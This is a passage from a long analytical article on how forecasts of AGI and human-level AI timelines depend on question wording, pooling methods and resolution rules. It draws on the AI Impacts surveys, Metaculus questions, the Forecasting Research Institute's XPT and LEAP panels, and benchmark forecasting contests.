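| 10% chance of HLMI | 2029 | 2027 | 2 years earlier |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |

Before that, the HLMI date had hardly moved, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

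### Sixty-nine years between tasks and occupations

The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation was 69 years in the 2023 survey and more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is not an accident of one sample.

It is also incoherent if machines that can do every task can do every occupation too, which seems a natural assumption. Full automation by 2047 must then be at least as probable as HLMI by 2047, which the first group put at 50%.

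The second group gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. An exponential curve, the simplest kind of gamma distribution, fits both points closely and gives about 16% by 2047. So the group that should have given the higher probability gave one about 34 points lower. At least one of the groups must be wrong by 17 points or more.

The pooled forecasts, which are the ones people quote, are inconsistent, but each respondent may have been consistent because nobody answered both questions. A researcher asked for both dates together might have noticed the conflict and changed one of them.

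Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the gap. One is that they told only the HLMI respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the others could have allowed for a war or an economic collapse. But this can't explain much of the gap by itself. Even if a disruption made full automation by 2047 impossible, respondents would have to put the chance of one at about 68% for their forecast to fall from 50% to 16%, and probably few AI researchers think a disruption that likely.

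The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about an occupation that is especially hard to automate, they may well give a later date for all occupations. The HLMI respondents weren't asked these questions first. AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking some of them to name a task they expect to be among the last automated before they give a date for HLMI.

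Another possibility is that people think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The occupations respondents named are some evidence against this. The largest category was computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners and technicians (56), management (49), and arts and media (39). Healthcare includes surgeons, but none of the five categories covers the building trades. If slow progress in robotics explained the late dates, respondents should have named electricians and plumbers more often.

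Finally, respondents may have forecast when employers would replace people, even though both definitions told them to consider feasibility, not adoption. Occupations, unlike tasks, bring to mind licenses, customers and colleagues. If so, an explicit instruction was not enough to keep respondents to the definition.

AI Impacts tested the questions on people who took the survey while saying aloud what they thought each question meant. Its definitions are more careful than most in the public debate, yet the forecasts still showed a gap of 69 years. Written criteria determine how a judge settles a question, but they don't ensure that forecasters think of them when choosing a number.

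### Asking for a year or for a probability

The other experiment is a cleaner test because both groups read the same definition of HLMI. Respondents asked to name a year for each probability gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, by 2040. Those asked for a probability for each year gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years, by 2057.

On an exponential curve with its median at 34 years, the chance of HLMI within 17 years is about 29%. The two groups' forecasts for the same event by the same date therefore differed by roughly 21 percentage points. A better definition could not remove this difference, because both groups had the same definition.

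The cause is unclear. A list of periods such as ten, twenty and forty years may suggest a range for the answer, and people may be reluctant to give a high probability to such a momentous event when asked about it directly. Grace and colleagues do not know which form gives more accurate answers, so they weighted the two equally. The published date of 2047 therefore falls between the dates that each form would have given alone, 2040 and 2057.

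The two forms gave answers 17 years apart, which is more than the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between 2022 and 2023. A reader comparing surveys by different organizations could therefore easily mistake a change of question for a change of opinion. Comparisons within the AI Impacts series are safer because the questions stayed almost the same. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. Researchers did move their forecasts earlier, though the surveys give only a rough idea of where those forecasts stood.

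### Narrow milestones in the same surveys

Respondents in 2023 also forecast when AI could do 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, wiring a new home, building a payment-processing site from scratch, and downloading and fine-tuning a language model. Each person considered four tasks, so each task received about 250 forecasts. The pooled forecasts gave all but a few tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years.

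Forecasts for these tasks moved much less than those for HLMI. Of the 32 tasks that were also in the 2022 survey, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and on average the 50% date came forward by one year. Most of the tasks were expected within a few years, which leaves less room for a date to move, so the smaller shift doesn't necessarily mean that a concrete description makes a forecast more stable.

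Forecast dates for individual tasks came forward by one year on average, compared with 13 years for HLMI and 48 for full automation, but the contrast is smaller when each change is measured as a share of the remaining wait. Between the surveys, the wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24 and the wait for full automation fell from 142 years to 93, both falls of roughly a third. If a task that respondents in 2022 expected in 2030 came forward by the average of one year, the wait for it fell from eight years to six, or by a quarter. The narrow forecasts still look steadier, but by a much smaller margin.

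The same caution applies to the difference between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions. Grace and colleagues say the fixed-years form systematically produces later dates, and they give HLMI as an example, so a concrete description probably does not prevent the effect. If the effect is proportional, it would add four years to the forecast for a task that the fixed-probabilities group expects in four years, compared with 17 years for HLMI. A smaller error in years would help planners, but it would not mean that the forecasters were more consistent.

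Concrete descriptions did not produce agreement on dates either. Grace and colleagues report a wide range of plausible dates for both the tasks and HLMI. Respondents may not have realized how much they disagreed about HLMI. Their individual curves varied widely, but when 671 of them compared their own view of its timing with the typical AI researcher's, 44% thought they disagreed "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and only 10% "a lot".

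The task forecasts are also hard to reconcile with the HLMI forecast. Respondents expected machines to outdo human workers at every task in 24 years, but expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. These forecasts are not strictly contradictory, since human mathematicians had not solved most of those problems either, and a machine could be better than they are and still fail. But it is odd to expect machines to surpass every mathematician three years before they can solve a famous problem. Respondents seem to have judged HLMI as a single idea rather than working through the tasks it includes.

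### A looser definition and a second interview

A 2019 survey gives some evidence of how people respond when a definition changes substantially. In *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report forecasts from 296 researchers who had presented at two major machine-learning conferences. The survey used the term "human-level" rather than "high-level" machine intelligence, and defined it as the point when machines could collectively perform almost all economically relevant tasks.

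This should be easier to achieve than HLMI as AI Impacts defines it, because "almost all" leaves out the most difficult tasks and "economically relevant" leaves out those that nobody is paid to do. Yet the pooled forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060, almost the same as the 2061 that AI Impacts had found for "every task" three years earlier. The respondents were different people, and a general shift toward later dates between the surveys could have hidden a real effect of the wording. Still, the comparison suggests that forecasters don't attend closely to definitions, especially since switching from tasks to occupations, which should hardly matter, moved the date by more than sixty years.

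Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed a small group of the people who had answered in 2016. The group's pooled date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant. This 14-year shift may be noise rather than a change in what these researchers believed about AI, which is a reason to distrust small movements in such forecasts.

Forecasts for several nearer milestones moved earlier, while the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved later. If the later date was more than noise, this combination would be reasonable if researchers had concluded that the milestones were easier than they had thought but also less informative about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. It could also have occurred if they had never connected the two. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because it included no question about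 how reaching a milestone would change the longer forecast.

### From individual answers to a headline date

How analysts combine the forecasts can also change the date. In a made-up example, three respondents have 50% dates 10, 20 and 200 years away, and each one's forecast follows an exponential curve. Averaging the curves, as Grace and colleagues do, gives a 50% chance after about 25 years. Taking the median probability at each date gives 20 years, and averaging the three 50% dates gives 77 years.

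| Method of pooling | 50% chance after | 90% chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 25 years | 347 years |
| Median of the probabilities | 20 years | 66 years |

The two methods in the table give nearly the same 50% date, but their 90% dates differ by almost three centuries. By then the two more optimistic respondents are practically certain that the event has happened, so the date when the average reaches 90% depends entirely on the third respondent's probabilities. Both methods are valid, since averaging keeps the minority view in the forecast and taking the median stops that view from dominating the later dates.

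The 2016 survey shows a similar pattern. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives median answers of 50 years for a 10% chance of full automation of labor, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance, but the pooled curve in the same paper reaches 50% only after about 120 years. The medians appear to come from the respondents who named years, while the pooled curve also includes those who gave probabilities, so the form of the question may explain part of the difference.

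*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examined these choices for the 2023 survey. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with flexible curves that pass exactly through each respondent's three points, and pooled them by the median rather than the average. Changing the type of curve made little difference. The 50% date for HLMI was again 2047, and for full automation it was 2110, six years earlier than the date Grace and colleagues published.

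Treating the answers about tasks and occupations as answers to one question produced a much larger shift. Adamczewski combined them and obtained a single 50% date of 2073, 26 years later than the HLMI date of 2047. Journalists and researchers have quoted the HLMI date far more often than the date for full automation. Someone who quotes only 2047 in effect treats the "tasks" version as the right one, usually without giving a reason.

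Whether to combine the answers depends on why they differ. If both groups were forecasting the same event and their answers differed because of the wording, pooling makes sense, as when Grace and colleagues pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. If respondents to the occupations question were forecasting something else, such as employers replacing workers, the combined date of 2073 doesn't forecast either event. The data don't show which explanation is right, so both dates and the gap between them are more useful to a reader than the combined date alone.

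### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, and the respondents were again researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and summed them up in the subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The questions were almost identical to those of earlier years, and AI Impacts kept the different versions because it had already found that answers depended on them.

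At least one narrow forecast did not move earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the median respondent expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. The 2023 survey's forecast of 27 years implied 2050. The four-year difference is weak evidence that researchers changed their minds, because it is small for so distant a date and only a fraction of respondents consider any one task. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, the month AI Impacts published the forecast. If the solution holds up, researchers were still placing a concrete achievement decades away less than two years before it happened.

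### Which version to believe

Sarma and colleagues discuss framing effects alongside the known biases of expert surveys, but nobody yet knows which version of these questions produces more accurate forecasts, so it is unclear which answers are biased. The experiments show that if HLMI and full automation are as similar as they look, the pooled forecasts for them can't both be well founded. The 50% for 2047, the 16%, or both could be wrong. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates and not acting on the exact numbers.

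A set of forecasts must be consistent across versions of the question to be accurate, but consistency would have been only weak evidence of accuracy. If every group had answered 2047, they could all have made the same mistake about how fast AI was improving.

The narrow tasks could be used to test which form of question produces more accurate forecasts. AI Impacts also assigned respondents at random to fixed years or fixed probabilities for these tasks, and many of the tasks have forecast dates within a few years of the survey. Once judges have agreed on which tasks AI can do, analysts could compare the two forms' scores on several dozen outcomes, though the outcomes would not be independent. If one form did clearly better, that would be a reason to give it more than half the weight in the HLMI forecast, provided that people make the same kind of error about an event in 2047 as about one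 in 2027.

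## Forecasting platforms and expert panels with written resolution rules

The AI Impacts surveys define an event, but nobody is responsible for declaring that it has happened. Forecasting platforms and tournaments need someone to do this because they score their participants. Their organizers have tried three ways to settle whether AGI has arrived: listing tests that an AI system must pass, appointing a jury, and waiting for an economic statistic to cross a threshold.

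A forecast with none of these is hard to score, even when its author wants to. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, ended its nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Benaich grades the report's predictions every year, and of the previous ten he counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. But Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean analysis of the report, that the prediction doesn't define AGI. Benaich will have to choose a definition in late 2027, when he already knows which ones would make the prediction true.

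### Two lists of tests on Metaculus

Metaculus collects forecasts from anyone who signs up and combines them into a community forecast. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four conditions for "weakly general" AI. One system must be able to:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a chatbot from a person;
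- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

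Seven months later, Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened a harder question about "general" AI. Its conditions in March 2026, most of which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces, were that one system can:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio files, in which judges ask difficult questions designed to unmask it;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions and with suitable robotic hardware;
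- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many fields, compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
- solve interview-level problems from the APPS programming benchmark, counting only its first answer.

Both questions require a single unified system, so a chatbot bundled with a separate game-playing program doesn't qualify. For example, a weakly general system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem and describe its progress in a game while playing it.

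In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four conditions for weakly general AI as met, with only the video game remaining. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-3 with passing the pronoun test, GPT-4 with passing the SAT and GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test.

His count is a little generous. He credited three models, although newer ones can probably do whatever their predecessors could. Companies train language models on so much text that they would struggle to show a model had seen fewer than ten SAT exams. Judges for the Loebner Prize also asked chatbots Winograd-style questions, so a model that fools people in casual conversation may not qualify. Leading models scored above 90% on the harder list's exam questions in 2024, but robotics has lagged.

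### A video game and a model car

Montezuma's Revenge now matters far more to the forecast than Anthony probably intended. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) includes a map of the game's first level, which has 24 rooms. A player can finish the level after visiting only 15 of them by collecting three of the four keys and saving two until near the end. A system that learned to finish as efficiently as possible would skip nine rooms and fail the Metaculus condition. Its developers would have to make it explore rooms it doesn't need, and would gain little from this except resolving the Metaculus question.

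General-purpose models have meanwhile finished games that seem harder. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra completed the puzzle game Portal in 24 hours for $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. That month it also won NetHack, a dungeon game that Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports never having won. Astra wrote its own software for playing the game and won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. Neither result counts toward the Metaculus condition or proves that Astra could meet it. Kenny describes the NetHack run as open-book, with even the game's source code available, whereas the Metaculus condition restricts a system to the screen and the controls.

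If AI systems have already met the other three conditions, the forecast for weakly general AI is a forecast of when someone will run this one test and publish a convincing result. The table gives community forecasts that Metaculus published at different times. The last column gives the range from the date by which the forecast puts the chance of arrival at 25% to the date by which it puts the chance at 75%.

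| Question | Forecast made | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | December 2024 | December 2026 | September 2025 to October 2029 |
| Weakly general AI | October 2025 | August 2027 | March 2026 to March 2031 |
| Weakly general AI | Mid-2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| General AI | February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| General AI | October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
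| General AI | Mid-2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

Metaculus had not resolved either question by mid-2026. In 2023, the median forecast for weakly general AI was January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. That month passed without a resolution, though one missed median is little evidence of how well calibrated the forecasts are. The median has stayed between one and three years away since 2023. The median for general AI was less steady. Forecasters moved it more than three years later during 2025 and most of the way back by mid-2026.

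An unresolved question also doesn't prove that the event hasn't happened. The Metaculus (2023) question on weakly general AI resolves to the date when someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if judges recognize only later that it met the conditions. A confident, credible statement by the developers is enough, without a demonstration. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses settle it by majority vote. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market on the harder question, has a similar committee that can decide without a demonstration, so the resolution of either question may depend on a panel's judgment despite the listed tests.

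People who bet on these questions pay attention to the resolution rules. In the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one bettor chose "no" because of the Montezuma's Revenge requirement and the rule about a unified system. Another person refused to bet because the market also required agreement from industry experts, who they thought might be biased. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains more generally of "gaming resolution criteria" on prediction markets and Metaculus.

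80,000 Hours, a careers organization, argues in its review *Shrinking AGI timelines* that the conditions are both too strict and too loose as a test of general AI. An AI that could do remote jobs or help with scientific research might still fail because it couldn't assemble the car. A system could also pass every test and still be unable to do most remote jobs, because nothing on the list requires long projects or new scientific ideas.

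Some forecasters may also be thinking of the question's title rather than its conditions. In mid-2026, Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, their forecast for weakly general AI, puts superintelligence in January 2030. That is ten months before their median for general AI, which must also be able to build a model car. This order is odd unless they expect the robotics condition to delay general AI. It isn't a strict contradiction, because medians don't add up exactly and only 357 people had answered the question about superintelligence.

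### Nick Bostrom's verdict and the growth of world output

The Forecasting Research Institute used all three ways of settling the question with overlapping groups. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate on short-range questions in earlier tournaments. Participants worked in teams for four months and made their last updates on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, by Rose Hadshar and the institute, compares the answers.

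For the jury version, participants gave the probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also gave a date for "advanced AI", which had to pass a list of tests drawn from Metaculus's two lists. The tests were a two-hour Turing test, exam questions, APPS programming problems and Montezuma's Revenge. They did not include Metaculus's task of assembling a model car.

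In a survey after the tournament, the institute added two definitions. It defined AGI as any scenario in which cheap AI systems can fully substitute for human labor or bring about a comparably profound transformation. Its definition of transformative AI, which is much narrower than Open Philanthropy's, requires a year in which world output exceeds 115% of the highest output in any earlier year. Using the highest earlier year keeps an ordinary recovery from counting. If output fell by 20% and then grew by 20%, it would still be 4% below its old peak.

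| Event | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system passes the list of tests, median date | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| AI can substitute for human labor by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| "Transformative AI" (growth above 15%) by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| Growth above 15% by 2100, later survey | 3% | 10% | 5% |

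Linear interpolation between the superforecasters' forecasts for 2050 and 2100 implies about a 42% chance that Bostrom will have affirmed by 2070 that AGI exists. For the same year, they gave more than 50% to AI passing the list of tests, 13% to AI that can substitute for labor and 3.8% to explosive growth. Their probability of "AGI by 2070" therefore ranges from 3.8% to more than 50%, depending on the resolution rule.

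Different but overlapping groups answered the questions in each row. About 30 superforecasters answered the questions about Bostrom and the tests, while 78 answered the later survey, which had no incentives for accuracy and no team discussion. Only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom. These differences could explain some of the gaps, but probably not a fall from 42% to 3.8%.

The two growth forecasts are also inconsistent. In the same survey, the experts' median probability that output would jump by 15% was 16% before 2070 and 10% before 2100, and the AI experts' medians were 15% and 5%. The probability can't be lower for the later deadline, because any jump before 2070 also happens before 2100. The main difference in wording was that the institute called the event "transformative AI" in the question about 2070. Participants may have reacted to that name and paid less attention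 to the growth statistic.

The advantage of a jury over a list of tests is that Bostrom could notice that a system had passed a test by some trick, or that the one ability it lacked didn't matter. But forecasters have to predict his standards as well as the technology. The definition of HLMI that he and Müller used in their poll offers some guidance, though he need not apply it to AGI decades later. A question with a 2100 deadline also needs a rule for replacing him, since he would be 127 that year.

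Question writers sometimes need a panel to judge even a question that sounds statistical. *Long list of AI questions* asks whether at least 15% of US patents will be for designs generated primarily by AI, and relies on a "resolution council" to make the best estimate. World output is easier to use because statisticians already calculate it without having to judge machine intelligence. However, it also depends on how widely AI is adopted and on everything else that affects growth. AI could be capable of all human work while regulation, shortages or a war kept output from rising by 15% in a year.

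The tournament's superforecasters seem to have thought that AGI, if it arrived, would probably not lead to explosive growth. If every case of explosive growth also counts as AGI, their medians imply only about a 30% chance that growth above 15% would follow from AGI by 2070, compared with about 64% for all experts. Ratios of medians are rough, but they suggest that the groups disagreed about AI's economic effects as well as its timing.

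### A definition for a jury of panelists

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) combines written criteria with a jury. It regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In the eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two criteria:

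- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

"Commercially available" excludes a system that a company keeps to itself. The 2025 standard keeps the target fixed even if professionals become more productive by using AI. The definition is looser than HLMI because a system may fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. But the system has to succeed in every occupation, so the hardest one could still set the date. The cost limit is high enough that AGI by this definition could exist for some time before it replaced many workers. If an hour of an accountant's work costs $60, the system could cost $300 for the same work, and few employers would pay that.

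A footnote in the same summary words the definition differently, as the first year in which a commercial AI system outperforms "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This wording is stricter because the system must beat the best person, not someone at the 90th percentile, but it is also looser because it sets no cost limit and might allow the system to fail completely in some occupations. The two-part definition is more exact, and the institute gives it alongside the results, but the two wordings might not produce the same forecast.

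The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming that this happens, the experts gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The headline date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying by 0.8 puts it back.

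| Year | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Linear interpolation between the last two rows puts the overall chance at 50% in 2057 or 2058. This is a rough estimate, since the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. If the 80% were 90%, the same method would give 2053, and if it were 70%, 2063. Lee reports the panel's median as 2050 without stating the condition, and the institute's own heading also omits it.

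In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AGI much later than experts did. They no longer do, although the definitions and the participants have changed. Neither group's record on nearer questions is a strong reason to trust the later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI systems outpaced most panelists' benchmark forecasts, and Todd finds that superforecasters underestimated recent progress even more than experts did.

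### Shares of a panel and probabilities

Having the panel judge the outcome led to a reporting mistake in LEAP's first wave. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute reported this predicted share of panelists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

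The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three quantities that the institute had confused: the probability that progress is rapid, the probability that "rapid" is the panel's most common choice, and the share of panelists who choose it. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think the panel would choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress had been rapid, and with 20% probability if it hadn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then:

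0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%

In titotal's example, a person who believes that the chance of rapid progress is 23% should answer 37% when asked what share of the panel will choose "rapid". Of the 57 panelists, 49 would choose it if progress had been rapid, and 13 would if it hadn't. The institute scores answers by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share of votes. The expected number of votes is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21, which is 37% of the panel (titotal gives a rounder figure of 35%).

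A predicted share also doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. Someone who is sure the panel will split evenly should answer 50%, but so should someone who thinks progress is equally likely to be so fast or so slow that the panel will be unanimous.

Few people would work through this during a long survey. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question. Because the report also mixes up the three quantities, titotal doubts that anyone can know what the respondents meant by their answers.

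The institute corrected its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, and its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. But it defended the design on the grounds that a forecast of votes can be scored even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger of the institute added that a stubborn panelist who will always see rapid progress can still usefully predict what everyone else will say. He also thought the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence.

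Karger is right that votes can be scored, but the scores measure how well panelists predict the panel. titotal proposes asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then adding a scorable question about the panel. This would take respondents longer, but readers would get the experts' opinion of AI as well as a prediction to check in 2030.

The wave 8 question about AGI avoids the worst of the problem because panelists gave the probability of a majority, not a share of votes. But each answer still combines beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. In an invented example, one panelist gives AGI an 85% chance of arriving before 2100, with a 90% chance that the panel recognizes it if it arrives and a 20% chance that the panel wrongly recognizes it if it doesn't. Another gives AGI a 75% chance and puts the panel's chances at 95% and 35%. Both should answer about 80%. The median of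 2050 is also a forecast of when the panel will agree that AGI has arrived, which could be years after it does.

### Whether checkable criteria bring dates forward

Checkable criteria may make AGI look closer, because a list of tests can leave out the abilities that are hardest to measure. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' median date for the list of tests was 2060. That is about 17 years before their chance of Bostrom affirming that AGI exists reaches 50%, in about 2077 on a straight line between their answers. For all experts, the dates are 2046 and about 2056, a gap of about 10 years.

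Other results from the same forecasters show the opposite pattern. They gave growth in world output by far the lowest probability, though it is the easiest of these events to check. They also gave the written definition of AGI as a substitute for labor a much lower probability than Bostrom's verdict, which was much less clearly defined. A more precise definition brings the forecast date forward only if it removes requirements, and it can just as well add them, such as a 15% jump in output or a robot that can build a model Ferrari.

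Comparisons between platforms can't settle the matter either, because the forecasters differ as well as the definitions. In mid-2026 the Metaculus median for general AI was 2030, about 27 years before the rough overall median for LEAP's experts, and 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. In October 2022 the Metaculus median was 2040, while the tournament's superforecasters said 2060 for a similar list of tests, which 80,000 Hours treats as the same definition. The superforecasters' date was 20 years later even though their list left out the robotics test, the model car, so the choice of forecasters can matter as much as the choice of tests.

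A fairer comparison would randomly split one panel, as AI Impacts does, and give each group a different resolution rule for AGI. The organizers would also need to ask everyone how likely AGI is once the rule is met.

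## How forecasts of specific AI milestones have turned out

Questions about AGI may stay open for years, but dozens of questions about narrower milestones have already resolved. The results show how well people forecast AI when the target is precise. People have been naming a year for human-level AI for much longer, but those forecasts are far harder to score.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

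*How We’re Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 statements about the future of AI that two researchers had collected from publications since 1950. Of these, 95 included a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. The statements came in many forms, so Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year by which someone gave a 50% chance. If someone had dated only partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unadjusted. He also had to judge whether a phrase such as "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline.

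The same statements give different dates when they are interpreted differently. In its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and statements that weren't about general AI, added some predictions, and ended up with 65. Their median date was 2030 under Armstrong's coding, but 2037 when AI Impacts recorded the year by which each person implied that AI would more likely than not exist. AI Impacts noted that Armstrong's method could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

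Armstrong and Sotala found that predicted dates for human-level AI were widely scattered, with gaps of fifty years common even among experts. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 13 of the 33 (39%) they attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts had added nothing. They found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions came within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

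Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet, as Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The data had no column for expertise. The column they used recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, and "expert authority" was one of the categories. An expert who gave arguments or built a model therefore counted as a non-expert, and several people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

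Armstrong then recalculated the results after sorting the predictors into better groups. The share of predictions that fell 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% among researchers working specifically on AGI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. He still saw a tendency to choose that range in every group but the last, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". The tendency looks much weaker among AI researchers who don't work specifically on AGI than the original paper suggested.

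It is also unclear whether the expected wait has stayed the same for decades. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (0.13) between the date of a prediction and the predicted wait, but most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so the wait had little time to shrink. The six predictions from before 1980 were unusually optimistic, but AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that a larger survey from that period was not.

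AI Impacts compared similar groups of people and found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than predictions volunteered in public. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests two reasons why published dates lean early: optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

These 95 statements can't be used to measure calibration, because most give no probability, the median date of 2030 is still in the future, and scoring the earlier dates requires choosing a definition of human-level AI. The record was also bound to look too optimistic in 2012. Human-level AI had not arrived, so predictions could be proven wrong only for being too early, not too late.

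Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. In other fields, experts judge well when a task repeats, can be broken into parts and gives quick feedback, but a person predicting the first human-level AI gets almost no feedback. Forecasting next year's benchmark score is much closer to the tasks that experts do well.

### Benchmark contests and the 2022 tournament

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks on June 30 of each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH for June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, which they had considered very unlikely.

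In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored the second round, including his own published forecasts. The best MATH score rose to 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. Both were near the middle, as results usually should be. The Metaculus community forecast did slightly better than his. The Hypermind forecasters had the MATH result within their range this time but missed badly on MMLU for the second year running. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had estimated that combining two existing methods would give 74.2%.

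Even when a milestone is a benchmark score, the result that counts depends on the resolution rules. Soon after the June 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code reached 84.3% on MATH, almost 15 points above the official result. Steinhardt's contest didn't allow calculators, so that score would not have counted. A commenter pointed out that the Metaculus question seemed to have no such rule, so two groups with the same forecast could have been graded differently.

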